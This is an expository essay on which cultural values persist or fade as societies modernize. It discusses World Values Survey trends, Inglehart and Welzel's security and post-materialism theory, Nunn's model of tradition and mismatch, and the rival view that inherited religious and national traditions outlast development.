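# Which cultural values survive rapid modernization and which are shed first

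## What it means for a value to survive modernization

The share of people in Great Britain who thought homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% in 1981 to 66% in 2022. Over the same period, the share who thought it justifiable to avoid a fare on public transport stayed at about 2%, and views of bribery hardly changed. These figures come from King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023), an analysis of the World Values Survey, an international research programme that has asked national samples many of the same questions since 1981. A companion analysis, King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023), reports a similar contrast in what Britons want children to learn at home. Support for teaching obedience fell from a peak of 50% in 1998 to 11% in 2022, while support for teaching good manners fell only from 89% in 1990 to 85%.

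A society can evidently drop some of its moral judgements within a lifetime and keep others almost untouched. Sociologists, political scientists, economists and psychologists have tried to explain which judgements last, both in countries that grow rich and among people who migrate to richer ones. Some expect values that grew out of poverty and danger to fade first. Others expect religious and national traditions to outlast development. Still others think the outcome depends on the demands of modern work, on what people learn as children, or on which groups grow at the expense of their neighbours. These researchers disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the words "value", "core" and "survive" loosely.

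### Values, modernization and pressure

A value is a lasting judgement of what is good, important or permissible. Wan, Chiu and colleagues (2007) define values similarly in *Perceived Cultural Importance and Actual Self-Importance of Values in Cultural Identification*, and add that people rank their values by priority. People can therefore keep a value as their society modernizes but give it lower priority.

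Values are only one part of culture. *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (Nunn, 2022) borrows a wider definition from evolutionary anthropology, in which culture is any socially learned information in people's heads that can affect what they do. This includes customs, skills and factual beliefs as well as values. For example, cooks in most of Latin America traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash, which prevents pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency. A cook who switches to bread has given up a custom and perhaps a skill, but her view of right and wrong may not have changed. Similarly, when fewer people attend church or live with their parents, it does not necessarily mean that their values have changed.

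Modernization means the joint rise of industry, cities, schooling, income and bureaucratic organization. Researchers usually measure it with a few indicators. *Human Values and Modernization* (Korotayev, Zinkina and Meshcherina, 2019) uses income per head and the shares of the workforce in farming, industry and services. The parts of modernization can change separately (an oil state may get rich with little industry), so a correlation between income and a value does not show which part was responsible. Britain is also a slightly odd test, since it had industrialized long before 1981. South Korea went from farming to industry within a lifetime, and its survey of 2017–18 shows that modern attitudes do not all spread together. Only 5% of respondents named obedience as an especially important quality in children, fewer than in Britain, yet only 3% thought homosexuality justifiable.

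Adaptive pressure is the disadvantage that new conditions create for people or groups who keep an old value. A couple who want eight children face little of this pressure on a farm where children work, and a great deal in a city where each child spends fifteen years at school. Nunn sets out a simple model in which many people keep a value even after it starts to put them at a disadvantage.

In the model each person chooses once between two actions, and only one of them suits the current state of the world. The right action pays β and the wrong one costs β. In each generation there is a probability Δ of a shock, after which either state is equally likely. Some people pay a cost κ to find out the true state, and so earn β − κ for certain. The rest, the traditionalists, copy a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Copying is free, and it works well as long as shocks are rare and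 enough other people have done the checking. The two strategies pay equally when the share of traditionalists is

x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ)).

When β = 1 and κ = 0.5, traditionalists make up 89% of the population if the chance of a shock is 10%, and 57% if it is 30%.

If the world changes once, the people who check switch immediately, while traditionalists switch only when they happen to copy someone who already has. After t generations, a share x*ᵗ of the population still follows the old way. If 80% of people are traditionalists, about half the population still follows the old way after three generations, even though each of them would gain 2β by switching. Nunn calls this lag "mismatch". The survival of a value is therefore poor evidence that it still serves the people who hold it. As Nunn notes, the model leaves out copying between people of the same generation. Including it could speed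 up the change considerably.

The model also takes the pressure as given, but in real societies researchers have to measure it. They could use lost wages or worse chances of marriage. A researcher who infers the pressure from the value's decline has not explained the decline, because any decline would then count as evidence of pressure.

### Level and difference

A value can survive modernization through persistence of level, meaning that a group holds it as strongly as before, or through persistence of difference, meaning that the gap between two groups stays the same even if both have changed. If support for a norm rises from 20% to 50% in one country and from 40% to 70% in another, the 20-point gap persists, but neither country stays at its old level.

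Survey figures on good manners show that support for a value can fall while the gap between countries barely changes, or hold steady while the gap grows. In the United States, the share of people who called manners especially important for children fell from 76% in 1990 to 52% in 2017. In Canada it fell from 75% to 54% over a similar period, so the two countries remained within a couple of points of each other. Britain stayed at roughly its old level, so its gap with the United States grew from 13 points to 33.

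Much of the best-known evidence that culture persists concerns differences between countries. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes countries' relative positions as "astoundingly stable", and in the same paragraph describes populations becoming more secular as they prosper. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker had already found both massive change and enduring national traditions in *Modernization, cultural change, and the persistence of traditional values* (2000). Jackson and Medvedev (2024), however, found in *Worldwide divergence of values* that the differences between countries have widened on some values.

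Whether a gap has survived can also depend on how it is measured. In the invented example, the gap is 20 points at both dates. But the odds of support in the second country are 2.7 times those in the first at the start and 2.3 times at the end, so by that measure the gap has shrunk a little. And if support in both countries approaches 100%, the gap in points has to close, even if the two publics still differ greatly in how strongly they feel.

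### Four tests of a "core" value

The natural guess that societies keep their core values and shed the rest is informative only if "core" means something other than "likely to survive". Writers have used the word in at least four ways.

One test is whether all societies share the value. Family passes easily. In all but six of the countries surveyed, more than 80% of people call family very important, according to Our World in Data's *Family is very important to people around the world*. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz lists ten basic values, including security, tradition and self-direction, that are supposed to guide people in every culture. On that view, countries hold nearly the same values but prioritize them differently.

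A value may also be core because it marks the group. Wan and colleagues point out that researchers can find such values either by averaging what members themselves care about or by asking members what they think a typical member cares about. The answers may differ. In one study they cite, few college freshmen enjoyed drinking, but most believed that the others did. Wan and colleagues expected the perceived values to be more closely tied to how strongly people identify with their culture. They give the example of the American founders, who declared liberty and equality to be American values without first surveying Americans. The sociologist Jerzy Smolicz applied the idea of group markers to migrant families in Australia and held that some ethnic groups centre on their language more than others do. *Selective Multiculturalism*, a retrospective critique, recounts that Smolicz then promoted the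 language rights of some groups above those of others on this basis, so calling a value core can affect policy.

Another test of whether a value is core is how early people learn it. Children take in some judgements before they can compare them with alternatives, and these may be harder to dislodge later. The last test is whether many other traits depend on the value, so that people who gave it up would have to rearrange much else.

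Duty to parents shows how widely the results of these tests can differ. Almost everyone endorses it as a vague sentiment, but people agree less about specific duties such as obedience. The share of people who want children to learn obedience runs from 58% in Nigeria to 3% in Japan. As a group marker, the duty matters a great deal in countries with a Confucian heritage, where many people regard devotion to parents as a distinctive part of their civilization, but few Swedes would describe Sweden that way. It passes the test of early learning almost everywhere, since parents do most of the early teaching. How much else depends on the duty varies with the economy. Where old people live on their children's labour and land passes down the family, marriage, residence and inheritance all depend on it. Pensions and wages remove much of that dependence. Modernization can therefore turn a core value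 into an ordinary one by this last test, which makes the test awkward to use for predicting which values will survive modernization.

The worst mistake is to define core values as the ones that lasted, because "core values survive" is then true by definition. In 1981 only 18% of Britons thought divorce justifiable and 14% abortion, so an observer at the time could have put marriage and sexual restraint at the centre of British morality. Someone looking back from 2022 would be tempted to put honesty there, because views on fare-dodging and bribery had held. Both judgments sound reasonable, but the second relies on hindsight. The same reasoning would make good manners core in Britain and peripheral in the United States. To avoid this circularity, a researcher has to choose a test for what counts as core, classify the values using evidence from before the change, and then check which ones lasted.

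### The World Values Survey

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded the World Values Survey in 1981, building on a European study of the same period. The survey has completed seven waves: 1981–84, 1990–94, 1995–98, 1999–2004, 2005–09, 2010–14 and 2017–22. Jackson and Medvedev count 450,869 respondents in 105 countries. Only 76 of those countries took part more than once, and only 40 questions about social values appear in every wave. A sister project, the European Values Study, shares about half of the questionnaire. In the latest wave, the two projects together covered more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

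Each national team draws a new sample of adults for each wave, usually a thousand or more. Researchers can therefore follow generations over time but not individuals, and they must separately estimate how much of a trend comes from cohort replacement, the dying out of older generations. When opinion is evenly split, chance alone can produce a shift of about four percentage points between two waves of a thousand people each.

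The World Values Survey conducts most interviews face to face in respondents' homes (WVS Indonesia, *The World Values Survey*), but its New Zealand team posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll (World Values Survey Association, *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand*).

The questions on moral conduct use a scale from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable", with no labels in between. King's College London counts 8 to 10 as "justifiable", so even a large shift in someone's answer, from 1 to 7, adds nothing to that share. For the question about children, respondents choose up to five qualities from a list, so choosing one can leave no room for another. In Britain, the share choosing hard work has risen from 29% to 48% since 1990, and the share choosing imagination from 18% to 37%. Obedience may have been chosen less often partly because of these increases, without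 anyone coming to dislike it. The list has also changed, with ten items instead of eleven in the fourth and fifth waves and no good manners in the sixth.

Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed such answers into a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, deference to authority, conventional family norms and national pride, to secular-rational values, which place less emphasis on all of these. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and include low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in public decisions. The axes come from factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies a few dimensions underlying many correlated answers. The two axes account for over 70% of the variation between countries in ten indicators. Richer countries tend to fall towards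 the upper right. Welzel later reworked the horizontal axis into an index of emancipative values, which favour individual choice, equality and tolerance over obedience to the group.

Korotayev and colleagues question some of the items used to build the map. National pride counts as traditional, although nationalism is largely a product of modernization. Happiness counts towards self-expression, although it is hardly a value, and unusually low happiness in post-communist countries may have affected the results of the 1990s. The map also makes it hard to trace a particular value, because a country's position combines several values, and two of them can move in opposite directions without changing that position.

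An eighth wave began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand and is still under way. The organizers hope to cover more than 80 countries, but teams in Germany, Mexico and elsewhere were still looking for money a year later, according to a call for researchers by the World Values Survey (2025). Indonesia's team has interviewed 2,306 people. In Europe, fieldwork began in the first country in December 2025, with others following through 2026, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. The World Values Survey's news page listed no release of international data from the eighth wave by mid-2026, and *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026), a study from November, still relies on the sixth and seventh. Global comparisons therefore stop at about 2022 or 2023.

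### What survey answers can miss

A question about whether fare-dodging is justifiable measures approval. Only 2% of Britons approve, but many more could dodge fares and feel bad about it or excuse their own case. A norm can survive as something people profess long after it has stopped governing what they do in private. People also go on living by rules they no longer defend.

People also shade their answers towards what they think the interviewer wants to hear. This bias is probably stronger in a face-to-face interview at home, with relatives in earshot, than on a posted form, and stronger where an honest answer could bring trouble with the neighbours or the police. It distorts trends as well as comparisons between countries. If it becomes embarrassing to condemn homosexuality where it was once embarrassing to accept it, people's answers will change more than their views. British acceptance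 of casual sex rose from 27% to 42% between 2018 and 2022, a rise steep enough that it is worth checking whether the interview method changed as well as opinion.

The hardest problem is that words change their meaning while the questionnaire stays the same. The King's College London analysis *love thy neighbour* explains that the survey's organizers keep old wording because new wording would break the trend. But the question on homosexuality meant something different to Britons in 1981, when same-sex couples could not marry, than in 2022, when they could. Translation adds to the problem. Japan, South Korea and China are the countries best known for teaching respect for parents, yet they have the lowest shares of people who want children to learn obedience, lower than Sweden's. Either that respect has gone, or the survey's word for obedience does not capture it. Stable answers deserve as much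 suspicion as changing ones, because the 85% of Britons who prized good manners in 2022 may have had quite different manners in mind from the 89% in 1990.

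## The view that values rooted in insecurity go first

Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel expect modernizing societies to first shed the values that helped people live with hunger, disease and violence. Where one bad harvest can kill, it makes sense to obey a strong leader, have many children and distrust strangers, and parents teach these habits as duties. In a country where almost everyone survives to old age, the same duties are still a heavy burden but protect people from very little. In *Cultural Evolution* (2018), Inglehart calls the older response to danger the "authoritarian reflex".

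The theory gives no reason to expect all moral views to loosen. Bribery does harm in rich countries as well as poor ones, so security gives people no new reason to approve of it. This fits the British figures, in which views of homosexuality changed enormously while views of bribery and fare-dodging hardly changed.

### Scarcity and upbringing

*The Silent Revolution in Europe* (Inglehart, 1971) suggested that changed childhood conditions were giving young Europeans different political priorities from their elders. The argument has two premises, which *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) calls the scarcity hypothesis and the socialization hypothesis.

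According to the scarcity hypothesis, people give priority to whatever they need most urgently. Almost everyone wants both food and freedom, but hungry people put food first. The idea resembles diminishing marginal utility in economics, where the more of something people have, the less they value another unit of it. People's priorities depend on existential security, the sense that they can take survival for granted. This sense depends on the welfare state as well as on income, so income per head is only a rough guide to it.

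According to the socialization hypothesis, priorities form largely before adulthood and change relatively little afterwards. People who grew up hungry keep many of their old priorities even after they become comfortable. A society's values therefore change mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

Together the premises imply a long delay, and a rough calculation shows how long. Suppose a country becomes secure in year 0, and everyone aged *a* or younger at that point is still young enough for the new conditions to shape their priorities. Suppose also that adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78. After *t* years, the share of adults who grew up secure is

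s = (t + a − 18) / 60.

People born after the change make up half of all adults after 48 years. Including those who were ten or younger when it happened shortens this to 38 years. *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart, 2017) reports a similar lag of 40 to 50 years between the time when Western societies became secure after the Second World War and related changes such as the legalization of same-sex marriage.

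Deference should be among the values that weaken, because it requires people to put an authority's goals before their own. Inglehart argues that they do so willingly under threat of invasion, disorder or economic collapse, and less willingly when they feel safe. By the same reasoning, secure parents have less reason to train children in obedience. Strict sexual norms also require sacrifice, since they confine sex to marriage and reproduction. These norms help a family line continue when many children die, but they are much less necessary when nearly all children live.

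Some of the predictions about upbringing have been less accurate. Inglehart expects parents in secure societies to put less stress on hard work and more on imagination, but in Britain support for teaching hard work has risen as much as support for teaching imagination.

The main evidence comes from surveys that asked people to choose the most important goals for their country. Inglehart calls people "materialists" if they choose goals such as order and stable prices, and "post-materialists" if they choose goals such as free speech and more say in government decisions. In 1970, in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over. Among those aged 18 to 25, post-materialists were slightly ahead.

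Inglehart followed the same birth cohorts in repeated surveys until 2006 to see whether the young would grow more materialist as they aged, which a single survey could not show. Recessions and inflation pushed every cohort towards materialism for a while, but the cohorts recovered, and most ended up slightly more post-materialist than they had begun. In the six countries together, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly more numerous. In the United States, materialists went from outnumbering post-materialists by three to one to being outnumbered by two to one.

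*After Postmaterialism... a Comment* points out that the theory also implies that young and old should hold similar values wherever living conditions have stagnated. Inglehart reports that in poor countries that had seen little growth for five decades, young and old were about equally likely to hold traditional values. If being young in itself made people less traditional, a gap should have appeared there too.

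### Two phases of modernization

People become secure gradually, and early industrialization may even make them more materialist. Inglehart thought India and China were still at that stage in 2008. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) therefore divides modernization into two phases, which correspond to the two axes of the World Values Survey map.

In the industrial phase, people leave farms for factories and offices, bureaucracies grow, and authority becomes more centralized. Religion loses influence, and people move from traditional towards secular-rational values. They still take orders, but from secular authorities such as the state, the firm or the party instead of religious ones. Industrial societies have been fascist and communist as well as democratic.

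The post-industrial phase begins when services and knowledge work replace much of industry. Inglehart and Welzel give two reasons why people then move from survival values towards self-expression. Prosperity and the welfare state let a generation grow up taking survival for granted, and many jobs now require people to use their own judgement rather than follow a factory routine. Inglehart and Welzel expect religious authority to weaken first, and deference to authority in general only later. The effects of greater security and the new jobs are hard to separate because both arrived in the same countries at about the same time. Inglehart and Welzel also accept that a country's religious history has a lasting effect on its values.

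### Why sexual freedom came late

Welzel emphasizes what people are now able to do more than what they no longer fear. *Evolution, Empowerment and Emancipation* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2013) starts from "action resources", the means ordinary people have for carrying out their own plans. Technological progress increases these resources, which makes freedoms more useful. The right to choose an occupation is of little use to a villager who can only farm, but very useful to a granddaughter who has a degree and lives in a city. Welzel uses the term "utility ladder of freedoms" for the idea that, as people's options grow, they come to value the freedoms that let them use those options.

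Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015) found in *Emancipating Sexuality* that people accepted sexual freedom later than the other three parts of Welzel's index of emancipative values. The explanation so far is therefore incomplete, since it would lead us to expect people to accept all four together. They measured support for sexual freedom by how far people thought homosexuality, abortion and divorce justifiable. All the scores run from 0 to 1. The averages come from the latest survey in each of up to 93 societies, and the changes come from eleven rich countries between 1981 and 2008.

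| Part of emancipative values | Average support | Change in rich countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender equality | 0.56 | +0.10 |
| Personal autonomy | 0.44 | +0.18 |
| A say for the people | 0.36 | +0.12 |
| Sexual freedom | 0.31 | +0.20 |

Sexual freedom had the least support, but that support was growing fastest. It also divided people most, with national averages ranging from 0.03 in Bangladesh to 0.80 in Sweden.

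Alexander and colleagues attribute the delay to religion. Where many children die and most people are poor, families depend on high fertility, and the promise of salvation makes a hard life easier to accept. Religion and strict sexual norms therefore suit the same conditions. Religion also sustains the norms after they lose their practical use, so better living conditions have to weaken religion before they can change sexual morality.

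They tested this on some fifty societies with surveys at least ten years apart. They measured living conditions with an index of "life opportunities" that combines life expectancy, fertility, schooling, income and income equality. Where the index rose more, support for sexual freedom also rose more. When they replaced life opportunities with the decline of religion in the model, it became by far the strongest predictor. A one-unit increase in secularity went with a 0.58 increase in support for sexual freedom, against 0.28 for life opportunities in the earlier model. Across generations, better conditions in a cohort's youth predicted its secularity, and secularity during a cohort's youth predicted its later support for sexual freedom. They found no effect in the other direction.

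East Asia is an exception. China and Vietnam are very secular but were strict about sex, and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong were also stricter than their secularity would suggest. Alexander and colleagues reply that religion was never the main guardian of family norms in Confucian societies. That is plausible, but it means that something other than religion can protect those norms, and the theory does not identify it in advance. The region's traditions kept support for sexual freedom lower but did not slow its rise.

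The norms that kept birth rates high are among those most deeply rooted in high mortality, yet they outlasted much of the resistance to women's equality. This complicates the idea that values rooted in insecurity go first. How soon a value weakens seems to depend both on how much insecurity first encouraged it and on what else supports it.

### Slow change, then fast

Inglehart (2018), in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, calls the older rules "pro-fertility norms". They prescribe traditional roles for men and women and stigmatize any sex not linked with reproduction. "Individual-choice norms", which accept gender equality, divorce, abortion and homosexuality, are replacing them. Using surveys of 80 countries from 1981 to 2014, Inglehart and colleagues argue that these norms changed differently from other values: for decades they shifted only as fast as younger generations replaced older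 ones, and then much faster.

They attribute the acceleration to conformity. As long as most people condemned homosexuality, those with no strong opinion had a reason to condemn it too. Once enough tolerant people had replaced their elders, tolerance came to look like the majority view in rich countries, and the pressure to conform began to favour it. Inglehart cites the US Supreme Court, where even elderly judges supported same-sex marriage in 2015.

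Some of Inglehart's earlier figures confirm that cohort replacement was too slow to account for the change. In Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands combined, the share of people who thought homosexuality never justifiable fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006. In 1981, 75% of people aged 65 and over held this view, as did 34% of those aged 18 to 24. In the simple population used above, 58% of the adults of 2006 had already been adults in 1981. If they had all kept their views, at least 34% of them would still have held this one, or about 20% of all adults. For the total to be 21%, only about 3% of those who came of age after 1981 could have held it. It is much more likely that many older people changed their minds, or at least their answers. Alexander and colleagues likewise found that in rich countries each cohort grew more accepting of sexual freedom as it aged, while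 the gaps between cohorts remained.

These results somewhat weaken the socialization hypothesis. If adults can revise their judgement of homosexuality in middle age, upbringing does not fix such judgements as firmly as the hypothesis implies. Inglehart and colleagues treat the rapid phase as an exception to the normal pace of change. But to predict the next exception, a researcher would have to specify beforehand how much support a new norm needs before conformity starts to favour it.

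The long lag also makes the theory hard to refute. Few South Koreans accept homosexuality, for example, despite their country's wealth. A defender can answer that much of the adult population grew up poor. If South Korea became secure around 1990, a lag of 40 to 50 years would put the comparable change in the 2030s. This answer is legitimate as long as defenders do not postpone the date if the change has not happened by then.

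### Is security the cause?

Countries that grow rich also build schools and universities, and their people gain access to contraception and foreign media. Any of these could weaken old values without making anyone feel safer. A student may learn to question authority at university, and reliable contraception removes one practical reason for forbidding sex outside marriage.

Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that schooling explained the generation gap better than early security did. They used surveys conducted between 1973 and 1984 in eight Western European countries, plus one from the European part of the Soviet Union. Once they controlled for education and the economy at the time of the survey, economic conditions in a person's youth had no significant effect on post-materialism. An earlier study by the political scientist Russell Dalton had instead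 found that national income in childhood was the strongest predictor. But Dalton compared cohort averages, used surveys from a single year and left out current economic conditions.

Duch and Taylor also doubt that growth makes people secure, since it can destroy jobs and depress some wages. They cite evidence that post-materialism sometimes rises with unemployment, the reverse of what Inglehart's theory implies. The likely reason is that the questionnaire's standard list of goals includes fighting rising prices but omits protecting jobs.

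The youngest Europeans in Inglehart's data help test whether schooling or security drove the change in values. People born between 1966 and 1985 generally stayed in education longer than the cohorts before them, but they grew up with higher unemployment, welfare cuts and little growth in most people's real incomes. If schooling were the cause, they should have been the most post-materialist cohort. In 2006 they were slightly less post-materialist than the two cohorts before them, as the security account predicts. Yet large differences between generations remained on the broader scale of self-expression values, which includes views of homosexuality and gender roles. Stagnating security may have halted the change in political priorities, but something else, perhaps conformity or schooling, seems to have kept sexual norms changing.

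*A Sibling Study of Value Preferences* (2007) traced the political priorities of German siblings over two decades and found that the environment they had shared before adulthood had lasting effects. This supports the socialization hypothesis, at least for post-materialism. It is weaker evidence for the scarcity hypothesis, because siblings share their parents' education and religion as well as their income.

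Alexander and colleagues cannot separate the causes either, because their index of life opportunities already includes schooling and fertility. Fertility is a particular problem because contraception and abortion both reduce it. A country could therefore score higher on the index partly because its people had already relaxed their sexual norms. For earlier decades, the study had to rely on literacy and urbanization, which measure modernization in general and are weak measures of security.

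In the study, a person's own education made a fairly small difference to their support for sexual freedom, with a gap of 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale between the least and the most educated. The life opportunities of the whole society mattered more, so a graduate in a poor, religious country may be less accepting than a school-leaver in a rich, secular one. This counts against the idea that schools change people one at a time, although widespread schooling could still change opinion across a society.

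General exposure to international exchange had no separate effect on support for sexual freedom, but the values of culturally similar countries had an estimated effect of 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 for life opportunities. Imitation may therefore matter about as much as conditions at home, unless similar countries went through the same changes together. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that any causal reading of their results remains partly speculative without experiments or surveys that follow the same people over time.

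### Reversals and backlash

If security weakens old values, losing it should bring some of them back. Inglehart and Welzel say this happened in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression, and in most of the former Soviet republics during the 1990s. Alexander and colleagues found that in countries such as Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, where life opportunities improved least, people became more religious and support for sexual freedom did not rise as it did elsewhere.

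The timing fits, but the collapse of communism both made people poorer and ended decades of official hostility to religion. Many people might have returned to the church even if the economy had been booming. Alexander and colleagues themselves write of religion's resurgence after "a failed secular doctrine".

Duch and Taylor point to high levels of post-materialism in the last Soviet years, despite a weak economy. Inglehart attributed this to the secure jobs, low rents and free medical care that communist states had provided. Duch and Taylor object that this explanation makes the theory impossible to refute, because a researcher can describe any poor country with many post-materialists as secure. The objection is strong, but it would be much weaker if researchers measured security separately, for instance by the risk of losing a job or a home, before they looked at people's values.

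Inglehart later reported that materialists in Russia outnumbered post-materialists by 28 to 1. If both sets of results are sound, adults who had grown up under Soviet welfare changed their priorities within a few years of losing it. The scarcity hypothesis can explain this change more easily than the socialization hypothesis can, and it agrees with Duch and Taylor's finding that people respond to current conditions.

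The apparent reversal in rich democracies is the rise of parties that combine hostility to immigration with appeals to order and tradition. Inglehart and Norris, in *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* (2017), argue that culture explains who votes for these parties, while falling security explains why more people do so than thirty years ago. In European Social Survey data from 32 countries, all five cultural measures, including views of immigrants, predicted support for these parties, but only one of five economic measures did. Older and more religious voters had disliked the new values from the start. On this view, stagnant incomes, insecure jobs and large-scale immigration then made voters of every generation more receptive to these parties.

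Inglehart and Norris use Denmark as an example. A Danish newspaper's cartoons of Muhammad set off an international crisis in 2005–06, but there was no backlash at the polls. The backlash came after the financial crisis, when the anti-Muslim Danish People's Party won 27% of the vote in 2014, up from 7% in 2004. In both years cultural attitudes best predicted who supported the party. Inglehart and Norris call their conclusions tentative because they lacked the long series of surveys needed to track the populist vote by cohort.

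The generational part of this argument looks weaker now. *The Cultural Origins of Populism* (2025) finds that a divide in values between generations helps to explain populism only in specific cases. The security part depends on a looser meaning of "security". Inglehart traces today's insecurity to growing inequality, and accepts that rich societies have abundant resources. A French factory worker who fears redundancy is insecure in an ordinary sense, but is unlikely to starve. If relative decline is enough to revive old values, the theory has to explain why they did not revive in the many earlier periods when some groups fell behind.

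A populist vote is also a poor measure of whether old values have returned. Voters may want less immigration without wanting to restrict divorce or make women stay at home. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, which Inglehart attributes to the authoritarian reflex, but Britons were still far more accepting of homosexuality in 2022 than in 1981.

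## The view that inherited traditions outlast development

Security alone cannot explain why rich countries differ so much from one another. Japan is about as safe as Sweden but stricter about sex, and Americans stayed far more religious than either through a century of wealth. A rival view, which starts from these differences, is that societies can industrialize and grow rich without giving up what sets them apart, because each generation takes most of its values from earlier ones and fits new conditions to them.

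### From Weber to multiple modernities

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic example in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05). Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save. Weber argued that anxious believers looked for signs of their salvation in disciplined work and thrift, and that this helped capitalism grow. Later generations kept the discipline after they had lost the belief. A value can therefore outlive the original reason for it, and can shape an economy as well as respond to one.

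The American political scientist Samuel Huntington extended the argument to whole civilizations in *The Clash of Civilizations* (1996). He distinguished modernization from Westernization, arguing that a country can build factories and universities without adopting Western individualism. Economic success may strengthen local traditions, because it gives a society the confidence to reject foreign models. People who leave their villages for a city may also turn to religion for a new sense of who they are.

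The Israeli sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt saw civilizations as less fixed. In *Multiple Modernities* (2000), he described modernity as a cultural programme based on the belief that people can remake society by their own efforts. The West developed the first version, and other societies then reinterpreted it through their own traditions. He considered even fundamentalist movements modern, since they use mass politics to rebuild society according to a plan.

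The idea is attractive but hard to refute, because almost any mixture of old and new can count as another modernity. Still, some survey results fit it well. Inglehart's *Modernisation, Cultural Change and the Persistence of Traditional Values* reports that large majorities in all twelve Islamic countries surveyed considered democracy the best form of government, though they rejected many other things about the West.

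### Heritage and income in 65 societies

Inglehart and Baker tested these ideas against the older expectation, held by thinkers from Karl Marx to Daniel Bell, that development brings pervasive cultural change. In *Modernization, cultural change, and the persistence of traditional values*, they used three waves of the World Values Survey, covering 65 societies and three-quarters of the world's population. *Exploring the Unknown* reports that the map's two axes emerged from both the 1990–91 and the 1995–98 surveys, although 23 more countries had joined by the later one.

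Inglehart and Baker found partial support for both the view that development changes values and the view that inherited traditions outlast it. People in richer societies relied less on absolute rules and were more tolerant, trusting and politically active. But historically Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian and communist societies still formed separate groups, and the differences remained after controlling for income per head and the make-up of the workforce.

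Levels of trust differed greatly between these traditions. In 19 of the societies, more than 35% of people said that most people can be trusted. Fourteen of the 19 were historically Protestant, three were Confucian, one was India, and only one, Ireland, was historically Catholic. Of the ten least trusting societies, eight were historically Catholic and none was Protestant. Trust rose with income, with a correlation of 0.60, but rich Catholic countries were less trusting than equally rich Protestant ones.

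Religious doctrine does not seem to keep the groups apart today. Inglehart and Baker found that people of different religions in the same country differed much less than people in different countries. German Catholics resembled German Protestants more than they resembled Catholics abroad, and Nigerian Muslims were closer to Nigerian Christians than to Indian Muslims. Inglehart and Baker concluded that religion had shaped national cultures long ago, and that schools and mass media now pass those cultures on to everyone, including minorities and unbelievers. If so, Weber's account explains how the differences began but not why they last.

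Communism lasted about seventy years in Russia and just over forty in Poland, yet Inglehart and Baker found that it left a distinct mark on values, as much older religions did. An "inherited" tradition may therefore be only two generations old, and a modernizing state may have created it.

Controlling for income also doesn't rule out the security argument. Britain and the Netherlands grew rich long before Spain did, so more of their adults in the 1990s had grown up secure and had secure parents. This early start could explain part of what looks like the legacy of the Reformation. But by the same reasoning, the United States should be one of the most secular countries in the world, and Inglehart and Baker found it unusually traditional for its wealth.

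In these results, all the groups' values changed as they developed, but the differences between groups persisted. This kind of comparison cannot show whether those differences were shrinking, and countries in the same region have in fact grown more alike since 1981.

### Why copying ancestors can pay

Weber and Huntington describe persistence in detail but do not explain why sensible people would keep following old rules. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) suggests that when conditions change little between generations, what ancestors did is good evidence of what works. The argument uses the model described earlier, in which some people give up κ to check which action suits the world, while traditionalists copy someone from the previous generation.

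That person may also have copied, and so on back to someone who checked. If there has been no shock since then, the traditionalist's action is right and pays β. If there has been one, the action is as likely to be wrong as right and pays nothing on average. Adding up chains of every length gives traditionalists an expected payoff of

β(1 − x)(1 − Δ) / (1 − x(1 − Δ)),

where x is their share of the population and Δ is the chance of a shock in each generation. When almost everyone checks, copying pays about β(1 − Δ). This is better than the β − κ that people get from checking, as long as Δ is smaller than κ/β. As more people copy, the chains grow longer and the copied actions go out of date more often, until the two strategies pay the same. If checking costs half of β, tradition disappears altogether only when the chance of a shock reaches 50% per generation.

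Tradition leaves nobody better off in this equilibrium. Everyone earns β − κ, the same as if they all checked. Traditionalists save κ by not checking but lose the same amount through their mistakes.

The model suggests which cultural values should last, although it does not include any specific ones. Suppose that people can copy in one area of life and check in another, that β = 1, and that the chance of a shock is 10%. If checking costs 0.2, about 56% of people copy, and 17% still follow the old way three generations after a change. If checking costs 0.8, 97% copy, and 92% still follow the old way at that point. A farmer can compare two kinds of seed in a few seasons, but it is very hard to find out whether a society does better if it honours the dead. People are therefore likely to change their farming methods quickly and their religious and moral rules slowly.

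Nunn gives the example of the Naskapi, an Indigenous people of what is now eastern Canada, who followed a hunting ritual without knowing its benefit. They burned an animal's shoulder blade and read the cracks as messages from ancestral spirits about where to hunt. The ritual in effect made them hunt in random places, so caribou could not learn to avoid them. People are bad at choosing randomly, and a sceptical hunter who relied on personal judgement might have caught less. Nunn argues that tradition works best when people have unwavering faith in it, which would explain why they often ignore evidence against what they learned from their elders. Such examples are hard to rely on, however, because an ingenious researcher can find a hidden use for almost any ritual.

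### The cost of mismatch

Faith in tradition becomes expensive when the world changes, because of the lag that Nunn calls "mismatch". At 2β for each person who keeps to the old way, the average loss per person, added up over all later generations, is

2βx* / (1 − x*),

where x* is the share of traditionalists. The loss is 1.3β if 40% of people are traditionalists and 8β if 80% are. A long period of stability is what makes the share high. The societies with the best reasons to trust their ancestors therefore lose most when modernization arrives.

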